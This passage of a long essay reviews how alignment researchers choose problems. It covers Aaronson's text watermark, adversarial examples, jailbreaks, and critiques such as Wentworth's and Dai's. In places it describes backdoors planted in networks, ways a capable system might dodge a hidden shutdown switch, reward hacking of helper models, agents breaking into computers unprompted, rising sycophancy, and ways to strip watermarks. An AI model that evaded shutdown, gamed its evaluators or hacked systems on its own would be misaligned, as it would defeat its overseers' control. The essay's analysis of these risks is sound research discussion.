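The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method for estimating the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights. The method tracks the statistical distribution of the inputs through the network, layer by layer, without running the network on any input. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in theory and in practice. It does not yet work for the trained systems that people use, whose weights are far from random.

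These estimation problems are the best that ARC has offered outside experts. Each has a number to estimate and a rival method to beat, so nobody at ARC has to judge whether an answer is promising. Winer thinks they are easy to divide among academics who each understand a different kind of function. One could extend the method to transformers (the networks behind language models), another could study abstract computing machines, and a third could study a system from condensed matter physics. ARC says it still learns something important from every new case.

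The rest of the agenda is harder to share. ARC also needs to handle the inputs that real users send, for which it has examples but no exact description. Winer says that this problem has recently become a series of definite technical questions, but that they still require too much background to give to outsiders. ARC has done the least work on what a system should be aligned to. This work requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and decent knowledge of the rest of alignment, and Winer knows of few people who have both.

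## Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

People on alignment forums have often proposed hiring a genius before deciding what problem to give them. They usually suggest offering a million dollars to Terence Tao, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2006, though most mean anyone of his ability. One commenter preferred Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, who has built his career on turning poorly organised areas of mathematics into proper theories, which is roughly what a pre-paradigmatic field needs.

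Some objections were practical. Tao gets many messages from cranks and would probably dismiss an emotional appeal from a stranger as another. Yudkowsky had reportedly heard that top mathematicians can't be paid to work on a chosen problem, though others pointed out that mathematics professors do leave for hedge funds. The standard objection, which was more serious, was that if Tao had accepted the money and asked what to prove, nobody had a well-defined problem to give him. Supporters replied that this was why they wanted someone like Tao, who could build the field from scratch.

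The closest real test began in 2022, when OpenAI hired Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin known for his work on quantum computing and computational complexity. Aaronson was an unusually favourable case. He had known Yudkowsky's arguments since about 2005, Paul Christiano had been one of his undergraduate students, and computational complexity had inspired the alignment method called debate.

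### A job without a problem

Aaronson's account, *OpenAI!* (2022), traces the job to the comments on his blog, where readers asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He answered that he would need a "potentially-answerable technical question", even a small one, on which he had an unusual angle, and that money was not the main consideration. He said he had a terrible record of working on things merely because he felt he should. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, read this and asked Aaronson whether he was serious.

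Aaronson had in effect asked for a well-posed problem, but he took the job without one. OpenAI wanted him to find out what complexity theory could contribute to making AI systems do what people want. He took a year's leave, worked mostly from Texas, and kept 30 per cent of his time for his quantum research centre and his students. The leave lasted longer than planned, and in an interview with The Texas Orator (2024) he said he was still on it.

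After a week of meetings with safety researchers, Aaronson still didn't know what to work on, but he had three candidates. The first was a theory of learning in dangerous environments, where a wrong query might kill the learner. The second was to define what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output and work out how hard one is to compute. The third was to understand how weaker agents can check the behaviour of stronger ones. When a reader asked about the computational complexity of alignment itself, Aaronson replied that most of the difficulty was in defining what it means to align one agent with another, and that an answer would take a whole subfield of computer science.

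The safety researchers Aaronson met were keener on complexity theory than he was. They hoped to use results about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy prover by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls, and a friend insists that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are really the same colour, the friend can only guess, and will get through 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. A theorem called IP = PSPACE says that a fast verifier can use questions to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long.

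The theorem appealed to people who expect to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but it applies only to claims that somebody has stated mathematically. In his November 2022 lecture, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson called this limitation the heart of the problem, because nobody knows how to state "the AI not killing humans" mathematically.

Aaronson had weekly calls with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. He recalled that Sutskever would praise his concrete projects and then ask for the mathematical definition of goodness, or for a complexity-theoretic account of an AI loving humanity. Aaronson promised to keep thinking, but found it hard to make progress on such broad questions.

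Aaronson looked instead for projects that passed three tests. Developers had to be able to use the result in existing systems, it had to address a real safety worry, and theoretical computer science had to be relevant to it. He had feared that nothing would pass all three. The last two tests resemble two of the four conditions, the link to safety and the fit with the expert's methods. The first test let him find out whether an idea worked, but it also steered him away from questions about systems far more capable than people.

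### The watermark

Aaronson's main project was a watermark for text, a hidden statistical signal that would let OpenAI show that one of its models had written a passage. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability *p*, and OpenAI's server then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Aaronson changed only how the server draws the token and did not alter the model.

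1. The model computes the probability *p* of each possible next token, as usual.
2. A pseudorandom function gives each of these tokens a number *r* between 0 and 1. It calculates *r* from the candidate token, the few tokens before it and a secret key. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone with the key can calculate them again.
3. The server picks the token with the largest value of *r*^(1/*p*).

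Raising a number below 1 to a high power makes it much smaller. If a token is unlikely, 1/*p* is large, so the token can be chosen only if its *r* is very close to 1.

Suppose a model has written "The cat sat on the" and considers only two continuations, "mat" with probability 0.75 and "sofa" with probability 0.25. The exponents are 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 for "mat" and 1/0.25 = 4 for "sofa". The table shows two possible sets of pseudorandom numbers.

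| *r* for "mat" | *r* for "sofa" | "mat": *r*^1.33 | "sofa": *r*^4 | Server picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.41 | "mat" |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.66 | "sofa" |

In the first row "sofa" has the larger *r* but still loses, because it is less probable.

The rule picks each token exactly as often as the model intended. Write *x* for the *r* of "mat" and *y* for the *r* of "sofa". Then "mat" wins when *y*⁴ is less than *x*^(4/3), which is the same as *y* being less than *x*^(1/3). Since *y* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability *x*^(1/3). The average of *x*^(1/3) over all values of *x* from 0 to 1 is

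> ∫₀¹ *x*^(1/3) d*x* = 3/4,

which is the probability the model gave to "mat".

The same holds for any number of tokens. The token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*) also has the smallest −ln(*r*)/*p*, as taking logarithms shows. This quantity behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that is equally likely to go off at every moment, at an average rate of *p*. When several such alarms run independently, the chance that a particular one goes off first is its rate divided by the total rate. The rates here add up to 1, so that chance is *p*.

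A reader of one answer therefore can't see any difference. Someone who asks the same question many times might, because the same key and preceding tokens always give the same numbers, so the server would keep choosing the same words unless it added fresh randomness.

### Finding the mark

To test a passage, OpenAI would use the key to recalculate *r* for each token that appears in it. This doesn't require the prompt, the model or the probabilities. If a person wrote the passage, the values of *r* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the watermarked model wrote it, high values are more common, because a high *r* helped each token to be chosen. The detector gives each token a score of

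> ln(1/(1 − *r*))

and adds up the scores. A token with an *r* of 0.6 scores 0.92 and one with an *r* of 0.9 scores 2.30. In ordinary text the score averages exactly 1 per token, with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 averages 1 + 1/2, one with a probability of 1/4 averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, and so on.

How quickly the signal builds up depends on how unpredictable the text is. For a model that faces the same two-way choice at every step, the table gives the text length at which the total for marked text is on average five standard deviations above the total for ordinary text.

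| Probabilities of the two tokens | Average score per marked token | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.50 | 100 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.42 | About 145 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.05 | About 10,700 |

If every token is completely predictable, as it might be when the model lists the first hundred prime numbers, the text has no room for a hidden signal. Aaronson proved an upper bound on the number of tokens needed, given the average unpredictability of the text. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype, and a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal.

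The scheme survives small edits. Changing a word affects only the few values of *r* calculated from that word, so the rest of the passage still scores highly. But Aaronson said from the start that the scheme can't detect text that another AI system has paraphrased. It also relies on whoever runs the model to add the watermark, so people who run an openly available model on their own computers can avoid it by drawing tokens in the normal way.

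OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched the database when somebody asked about a passage. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but it would be hard to answer such questions without revealing how other people had used the model.

Watermarking was an excellent problem for an outside expert. Aaronson could state it precisely, prove theorems about it and test his solution on a real model, and it required only cryptography and probability.

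### What became of the watermark

In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson said he hoped OpenAI would include the watermark in future models. OpenAI had still not released it by August 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and that the company was divided over it. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not. OpenAI said that translating the text or rewording it with another model could defeat the method, and that a detector might stigmatise people who use AI to help write in a second language.

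The mathematics thus turned out to be easier than putting the schemes to use. *Neurocryptography* (Stanford Mathematics Research Center, 2023), the abstract of a lecture Aaronson gave that October, already mentions "interrelated technical, conceptual, and social challenges" in using them. A company that is alone in marking its text can lose users, since students who want to cheat can switch to a competitor.

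Google went further and, by October 2024, had put its own method for marking AI-generated text into Gemini. Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) notes that Google published the method that month. Regulation may also change the incentives. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to make AI-generated text detectable by machine, a duty originally due to begin in August 2026. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular technique, but a rule that applies to every developer reduces the disadvantage of being the only one to mark its text.

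### The streetlight charge

On an alignment forum, someone who had recruited for the field cited Aaronson as evidence that hiring brilliant outsiders had already failed. The critic accused him of doing streetlight research with techniques from his previous field, and thought his work had not really helped AI safety. The critic had also tried to recruit International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the École normale supérieure, a selective college in Paris. The people who later succeeded in the field were those who already cared about the problem and were willing to share their work online, rather than the most brilliant.

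Part of this charge is clearly right. When a student asks a chatbot for an essay and hands it in as their own, the system has done what its user intended. The watermark deals with misuse by people and would not show whether a model is deceiving its developers or pursuing a goal of its own.

Aaronson's proposal for a cryptographic off-switch was closer to alignment. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had shown how to hide a backdoor in a simple neural network. A secret input makes the network produce whatever output its trainer has chosen, and nobody else can feasibly find the backdoor, even by inspecting every weight. This is a problem for interpretability, but Aaronson suggested using it for safety. Developers would hide a backdoor that shuts the system down. The system could not feasibly find the backdoor, so it would have to retrain itself from scratch to remove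 it.

Unlike MIRI's approach to the shutdown problem, Aaronson's proposal would leave the system's preferences unchanged and rely on it not finding the switch. But Goldwasser and her colleagues had proved their result only for shallow networks, and whether it extends to deep ones was an open problem. A capable system might also avoid the switch without finding it, by refusing unfamiliar inputs or training a successor. And the developers would have to realise that something was wrong in time to use the switch.

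Aaronson also kept thinking about learning in dangerous environments, which he called "Minesweeper learning" after the computer game that ends with one wrong click. He wanted to know, for example, how likely a perfect player is to win on a board of a given size with a given number of mines. This is a clear mathematical question, but he admitted that he didn't know whether the answer would contribute directly to AI safety. This is the only part of his work that, as he describes it, fits the streetlight charge.

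The best reply to the charge is that the watermark addressed a real misuse. Aaronson observed that most of the harmful uses of GPT he could think of, such as mass propaganda or impersonating someone to incriminate them, depend on hiding that an AI wrote the text. A good watermark would make all of these uses harder, though mainly for people who don't bother to paraphrase the text.

He also had a reason for choosing problems he could make progress on. For years he had stayed away from alignment because he thought a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to show researchers when they are wrong, and alignment had neither. Models like GPT-3 made experiments possible. In the slides for a later talk, *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) advises people to "start where you can make progress", whatever they are worried about. He hoped that what people learned from aligning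 current systems would help with later ones. Critics can answer that only some work on current systems helps in this way, and that researchers learn very little about controlling a superhuman system from building a watermark.

This was also the experience of one person over a short time. Aaronson had worked on safety for five months when he gave his lecture, and he had kept his other job. Christiano, by contrast, left quantum computing altogether and spent years bringing ideas from complexity theory into alignment.

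But the case counts against the view that better explanation would end the shortage. Aaronson could ask Christiano, Leike and Sutskever about alignment, and few outside experts will ever have it explained to them as well. He understood what they wanted but could not find a precise version of the most important part. The abstract of his November 2024 Rutgers talk, *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science*, described progress in AI safety as "almost entirely empirical" and still listed watermarking among the areas where theory could contribute.

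### Jacob Tsimerman

In July 2026 a mathematician of the calibre that the forum posts had imagined joined OpenAI to work on safety. Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old number theorist at the University of Toronto, had just received the Fields Medal. He announced the move at the winners' press conference in Philadelphia, when a journalist asked them about AI. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) describes it as a leave from the university and says Tsimerman is not giving up mathematics, because he wants to apply its formal language and methods of verification to AI.

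Tsimerman became interested in AI safety without first being offered a tempting puzzle. The year before, he had co-written *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies the ways AI could lead to everyone's death. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reports that Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important question of our time and an AI lab the best place for him to work on it. He also expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, so he has less to give up than Aaronson, who planned to return to quantum computing. If the forum critic is right that motivation matters more than brilliance, Tsimerman is a better test of the "hire Tao" proposal than Aaronson was.

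Many mathematicians disliked the decision. According to Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*, several called Tsimerman naive for hoping to change a company from within, and said he was frightening young people away from the subject. Some thought giving him the medal had been a mistake. He answered that people should talk about true things even when they are frightening.

Tsimerman has described a direction more than a problem. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he says mathematicians can help understand how systems of many AI agents behave and can look for proofs that these systems won't act in unintended ways. He wants "a very high level of assurance" because the stakes are so high. In the weeks before his move, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had already broken into other organisations' computers without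 explicit instructions to do so.

Aaronson's objection to formal verification applies here too. Suppose a company lets a group of agents handle its payments. A mathematician might be able to prove that no payment above $10,000 can leave the account without a human signature, because "payment", "$10,000" and "signature" all have exact meanings in the software. Proving that the agents never mislead the person who signs would be much harder, because somebody would first have to define "mislead" in terms of what the agents compute.

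Tsimerman knows from his own career how much a good problem matters. As a graduate student he read theory for eight months, grew increasingly anxious, and finally told his adviser, Peter Sarnak, "I need a problem." Sarnak gave him one from a field he disliked, and it became his first paper. Later Tsimerman found his own problems by learning a technique in one area of mathematics and applying it in another where nobody was using it yet. The critic faulted Aaronson for the same habit. It worked for Tsimerman in mathematics, as it did for the outsiders who won InnoCentive's contests, because somebody had already made the questions precise. Neither Tsimerman nor OpenAI has publicly named an alignment problem that he has taken up.

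## Adversarial examples and the worry about solving the wrong problem

The critic who accused Aaronson of streetlight research was judging one person's work over a short time, but some machine learning researchers have had a similar worry about a much larger body of work. In 2013 researchers found that a change too slight for people to notice can make a neural network mislabel a photograph. In one well-known example, a network went from 88 per cent confidence that a picture showed a tabby cat to 99 per cent confidence that it showed guacamole. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. They soon turned the discovery into a precise problem that drew thousands of papers, and some of those who worked on it came to doubt that it was the right problem.

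### The task

The standard version uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The rules let an attacker change every number by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 per cent. Write *x* for a photograph with its numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *y* for its correct label and *f* for the network. The network is robust at *x* if

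> *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ whose entries all lie between −8/255 and 8/255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs at which the network is robust. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because δ may be zero.

In whole steps, each number has up to 17 permitted values, so a photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted versions. Since nobody can check them all, testers run a standard set of automated attacks and count the photographs whose labels survive. This count is an upper bound on the number whose labels would survive every permitted change, and some early counts were far too high. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 published defences that later researchers showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. But false claims were fairly easy to expose. In a talk to alignment researchers,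 *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a new defence worked.

The task meets the first three of the four conditions at least as well as Aaronson's watermark did. A newcomer can understand it in ten minutes, and people who otherwise disagree about AI accept the same score. It also suits several kinds of expert. Mathematicians can try to prove that no permitted change alters a label, and physicists can study the geometry of the set of images that a network classifies as cats.

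### Thirteen thousand papers

Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. The list had more than 1,000 papers according to a reading guide by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation. Many of the papers are about other kinds of attack or data, but Carlini considers the robustness of image classifiers the most thoroughly studied problem in the field.

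The scores rose much more slowly than the number of papers. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, one of the stronger networks of 2019 has a robust accuracy of 59.53 per cent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from about 71 per cent to 74. In July 2026 the record was 75.28 per cent, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and no network on the leaderboard was newer than 2024. Carlini recalled that progress up to 2020 had looked roughly linear, and that extending the line would have given about 90 per cent by the time of his talk.

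Robustness also makes a network less accurate when nobody is attacking it. The record holder labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary network, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Bunzel points out that papers on robustness rarely report this comparison, so a company considering such a network can't easily tell how much accuracy it would lose.

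Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether bigger networks and more data would solve the problem of adversarial examples. They trained networks of many sizes, fitted a curve to the results, and found that robust accuracy should level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. In a small study, they then showed the altered photographs to people and estimated that people also label only about 90 per cent correctly. In roughly one photograph in ten, the permitted changes had altered what the picture seemed to show, so that the original label, such as "horse", no longer fit.

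So the problem was slightly wrong even as mathematics, because its definition assumes that a change of 3 per cent never alters the correct answer, and for tiny photographs that is sometimes false. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to fix the definition before anyone can solve the problem. This became clear only after about ten years of work, because the weakness shows up mainly in attacks on networks that are already fairly robust.

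### The stop sign

A more serious criticism came much earlier. Many papers had presented the task as a security problem, often with the example of a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues asked what a real attacker would do. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car's designers need to deal with missing signs anyway.

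Gilmer and colleagues went through the other common examples in the same way. A person who streams a boxing match illegally wants to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers don't mind if the picture looks odd. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes invisible. They also knew of no applied project that had used the standard rules to protect a real system.

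The bound is also a poor measure of what people notice. If someone shifts a photograph sideways by one pixel, nobody will see the difference, but many of the 3,072 numbers will change by far more than the rules allow. A defence might pass the official test and still fail on changes of this kind. Gilmer and colleagues took the best defence for handwritten digits, a simpler collection, and found that its accuracy fell to zero when they allowed any change that left the digit clearly readable.

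Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors, had helped set up the task. He and two colleagues had meant it as an easy-to-score toy problem, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best methods simply trained networks on the official measure, and they did not seem to carry over even to other kinds of small changes.

Goodfellow disagreed with part of the critique. His co-authors thought that a defence which causes more mistakes on ordinary images should count as making a system less secure. He preferred to ask how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison, a defended network was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. He also defended work on small changes as basic research that might matter for security later. However, later evidence on attackers favours the critics.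 In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), some of them from Meta and a security company, say there is abundant evidence of real attackers using simple tactics.

### A different link to safety

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Carlini co-wrote, gives the gap between people and machines as a reason besides security to study adversarial examples. A network can be better than people at a task and still do worse than the least informed person once somebody tampers with its input, which suggests that it makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from the way people do.

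The most direct argument that adversarial examples matter for alignment concerns AI systems that help to train other AI systems. Developers often use a helper network to score the main system's work. Training can then reward the main system for exploiting the helper's mistakes, as in the reward hacking that Kenton and colleagues observed, so the main system acts as the attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, rates a range of popular alignment methods by how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit its helper. It finds a high risk in many of them, including debate, and some risk in all, though it calls the ratings subjective.

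This argument shows why robustness matters for alignment, but it doesn't justify the rule that changes must be small. Training doesn't push a system to keep its output within 3 per cent of any reference point.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), two of whom are applied physicists at Stanford, avoid this difficulty in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* by considering all possible images. They estimated the dimension of the set of all images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90 per cent confidence. The dimension is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary and still belong to the set. (A sheet of paper in a room has two dimensions out of a possible three.) Natural photographs of cats vary in about 20 ways, but the network's set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, and much of it looks like noise to a person.

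A set with so many dimensions fills nearly all the available space, so any picture, of a dog or a lorry for instance, has a "cat" very close by. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, of dimension *d* in a space of dimension *D*. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

> (*D* − *d*)/6

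plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. For *D* = 3,072 and *d* = 20 the first term is about 509, nearly as far as one random image is from another. When the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions, the total is only about 50. They then compared 18 real networks and found that the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension, as this explanation predicts. Even the most robust were still far from 20.

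Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment, because in both cases a system must behave well on far more inputs than anyone can check. Failure on the warmup problem would be stronger evidence about alignment than success. If researchers can't make a network see cats as people do, they should doubt that they can give it human values, but a network that does see cats that way might still have any values.

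### From photographs to language models

By the mid-2020s most researchers in the field had moved on to language models, where the usual worry is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, argue in *Position* (2025) that this shift made matters worse. The table compares jailbreaks with the earlier problem of adversarial examples.

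| | Photographs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | The wrong label | A "harmful" answer, with no formal definition |
| What the attacker may do | Change each number by at most 8/255 | Type anything, and sometimes retrain the model |
| Who decides | The label on file | People, or another model that may itself be fooled |
| What researchers test | A fixed, published network | Often a company's system that changes without notice |

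Language models have the same weakness as image models, and later tests showed that some published defences for them, too, were weaker than their inventors had thought. The most useful lesson from the earlier work is probably to test a defence against someone who knows how it works and is trying hard to beat it. Carlini told alignment researchers that this also matters when there is no attacker, since a failure that a determined adversary can't produce won't happen by chance either.

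The methods carried over less well to text. Defences for photographs could rely on the bound, and some came with a proof, but nobody has a comparable bound for text. Automated searches found the worst cases for photographs, but human experts were still better at finding them for language models when Rando and colleagues wrote. After the talk, someone asked Carlini whether text would be easier to defend than images. He agreed that it might be, since text offers far fewer possibilities, but thought nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had worked.

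Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without also solving adversarial examples. For example, a company that promises its model will never explain how to make a weapon, whatever anyone types, would have to solve adversarial examples to keep that promise. It would take on much less of that problem if it instead promised to notice repeated attempts and suspend the account.

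Rando and colleagues nevertheless want more problems like the old one. For research aimed at scientific understanding, they recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems, arguing that researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving vaguer ones. They also report the opposing view, that the field has finally begun to work on real security and should expect that work to be messy. As a compromise, they propose that researchers state in each paper whether they are aiming for security or understanding, and that readers judge the paper by that aim. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for much the same in 2018.

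### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a forum post written as a postmortem, argues that most alignment research has gone wrong in this way. Wentworth had hoped that the field would stop being pre-paradigmatic. Some shared methods emerged, but in Wentworth's view they formed around whatever was easy to work on and left out the problems that human survival probably depends on.

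Wentworth explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, comes to understand why it is so hard, sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Neither has acted foolishly. Funders can see whether Bob has produced something, but they can hardly measure how it affects humanity's chances. After some years, most of the people in the field are like Bob.

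A third newcomer, Carol, notices that if an AI system tampers with its sensors, her usual sources of feedback are worthless. She wonders whether she could do without them, sees no way to begin, and within seconds is thinking about an easier problem. She justifies the switch afterwards, perhaps by saying that the simpler version will be useful progress, or that it will help to align near-term systems, which can then solve the rest.

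Wentworth's remedy is to recruit different people. Most newcomers had come through university effective altruism clubs, which attract fairly typical science undergraduates. In Wentworth's experience, people with about the ability and training of a physics postdoc are much more likely to see a way to make progress on problems that others find intractable. Wentworth, who has only an undergraduate degree, says recruits need the skill but not the credential. Wentworth also wants them to form their own community, so that the existing field's incentives don't influence them.

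Readers who later reviewed the post disagreed about its value. One replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible attention to tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of work is likely to produce. If two problems matter equally and a year's work is ten times as likely to solve one of them, almost anyone should start with that one. The choice is less obvious when the easier problem also matters less, and that is the case people disagree about in alignment.

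The same reviewer complained that Wentworth never shows that the field is streetlighting. Wentworth says that the post takes this for granted and refers doubters to other essays, which the reviewer found insufficient. The gap matters because Wentworth admits that selection favours easy problems whether or not they are the best ones to work on, so the story about Alice and Bob isn't evidence that Bob chose badly. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was mistaken about the technical background of researchers in the MATS fellowship programme, which, if true, would weaken the case for recruiting elsewhere.

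Leo Gao, who defends the ambitious approach to interpretability, argued that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. On this view a crowd of Bobs is normal, and critics should look at the best research. Carlini had met the same reply when he criticised defences against adversarial examples, and he answered it by plotting the record scores year by year, which showed that the best work had levelled off too.

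Adversarial examples fit Wentworth's account only in part. The problem was never easy, since the best network still fails on a quarter of the photographs, but researchers always had a score to report and a record to beat. They may therefore stay with a hard problem for years as long as it keeps producing results they can publish. The evidence about physicists is also mixed. Salvatore and Ganguli took up the most visible problem in the field, but they used it to study why networks have this weakness rather than to raise the score.

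### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, whose 2019 list was for philosophers, has a different objection to popular problems. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow an AI system's release while the problem is unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure enough that they will probably allow the release anyway.

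Suppose a system has one legible problem and one illegible problem. The legible problem delays the system's release, and researchers can use the delay to work on the illegible one. If somebody solves the legible problem first, the company releases the system sooner, with the illegible problem still unsolved. Dai concludes that solving legible problems may do little good or even cause harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

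Being legible in this sense is different from being well-posed. Any minister can understand the demand that an AI system should not lie, but researchers can't yet state it precisely. Few ministers will have heard of ARC's conjecture about reversible circuits, although it is precise. An outside expert could therefore follow Dai's advice by clearly explaining a neglected danger to the people in charge, without solving anything.

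The argument depends on leaders waiting for solutions. One commenter doubted that they would, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after a scandal in which its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders go ahead regardless, solving the legible problems is worthwhile. The commenter also warned that the legible problems may be the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would lead scarce researchers into fruitless work. Dai mentions another reply, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve legible problems, such as aligning current models, to gain the knowledge they need for the others.

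Several readers asked for examples, and Dai answered with a second post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It lists problems such as the difficulty of winning a race to build AI while taking safety seriously. Many of the problems are philosophical. Dai struggled to stay hopeful that the relevant people could be brought to understand them all, and thought future AI advisers might have to help.

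### Safety scores that follow capability

A researcher can also pick a problem that will largely go away as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

They began with 26 chat models and twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They combined each model's results into one capability score, choosing the weights that made the scores vary as much as possible between models. (Statisticians call this the first principal component.) It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. For *n* models without ties, this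 rank correlation is

> 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80 per cent.

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. A safety test that correlates with them about as strongly therefore behaves much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues regarded correlations below 40 per cent as low.

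| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% |
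| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The TruthfulQA figure confirms the worry that the statistician's answer key measured knowledge when the aim was honesty. The sycophancy figure is more alarming. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and the more capable models scored lower because they flattered their users more. Developers therefore could not expect this problem to disappear as models improved.

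Small changes in how a property is measured can greatly change its correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues scored the same models on two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One measure had a correlation of 20.1 per cent with accuracy and the other 95.5 per cent. They concluded that researchers can't rely on intuition to tell which tests are distinct from capability, and should publish each new test's correlation with capability.

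The study is less damaging to scalable oversight than it appears from the table. The debate experiments by Michael and colleagues used stories from QuALITY. A more capable model will answer more questions about a story correctly, but those experiments compared debate with consultancy while keeping the judge's ability roughly constant. Ren and colleagues make the same allowance for calibration, accepting the second measure for comparing methods on a single model.

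A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a test is worth improving on, as they acknowledge. Robustness to small changes is clearly distinct from capability. An ordinary network used by Salvatore and colleagues labelled 94.78 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, but none after small adversarial changes. Robustness was therefore an excellent choice of task by the correlation standard, but Gilmer and colleagues' objection to it still holds.

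### Evidence that would separate the two

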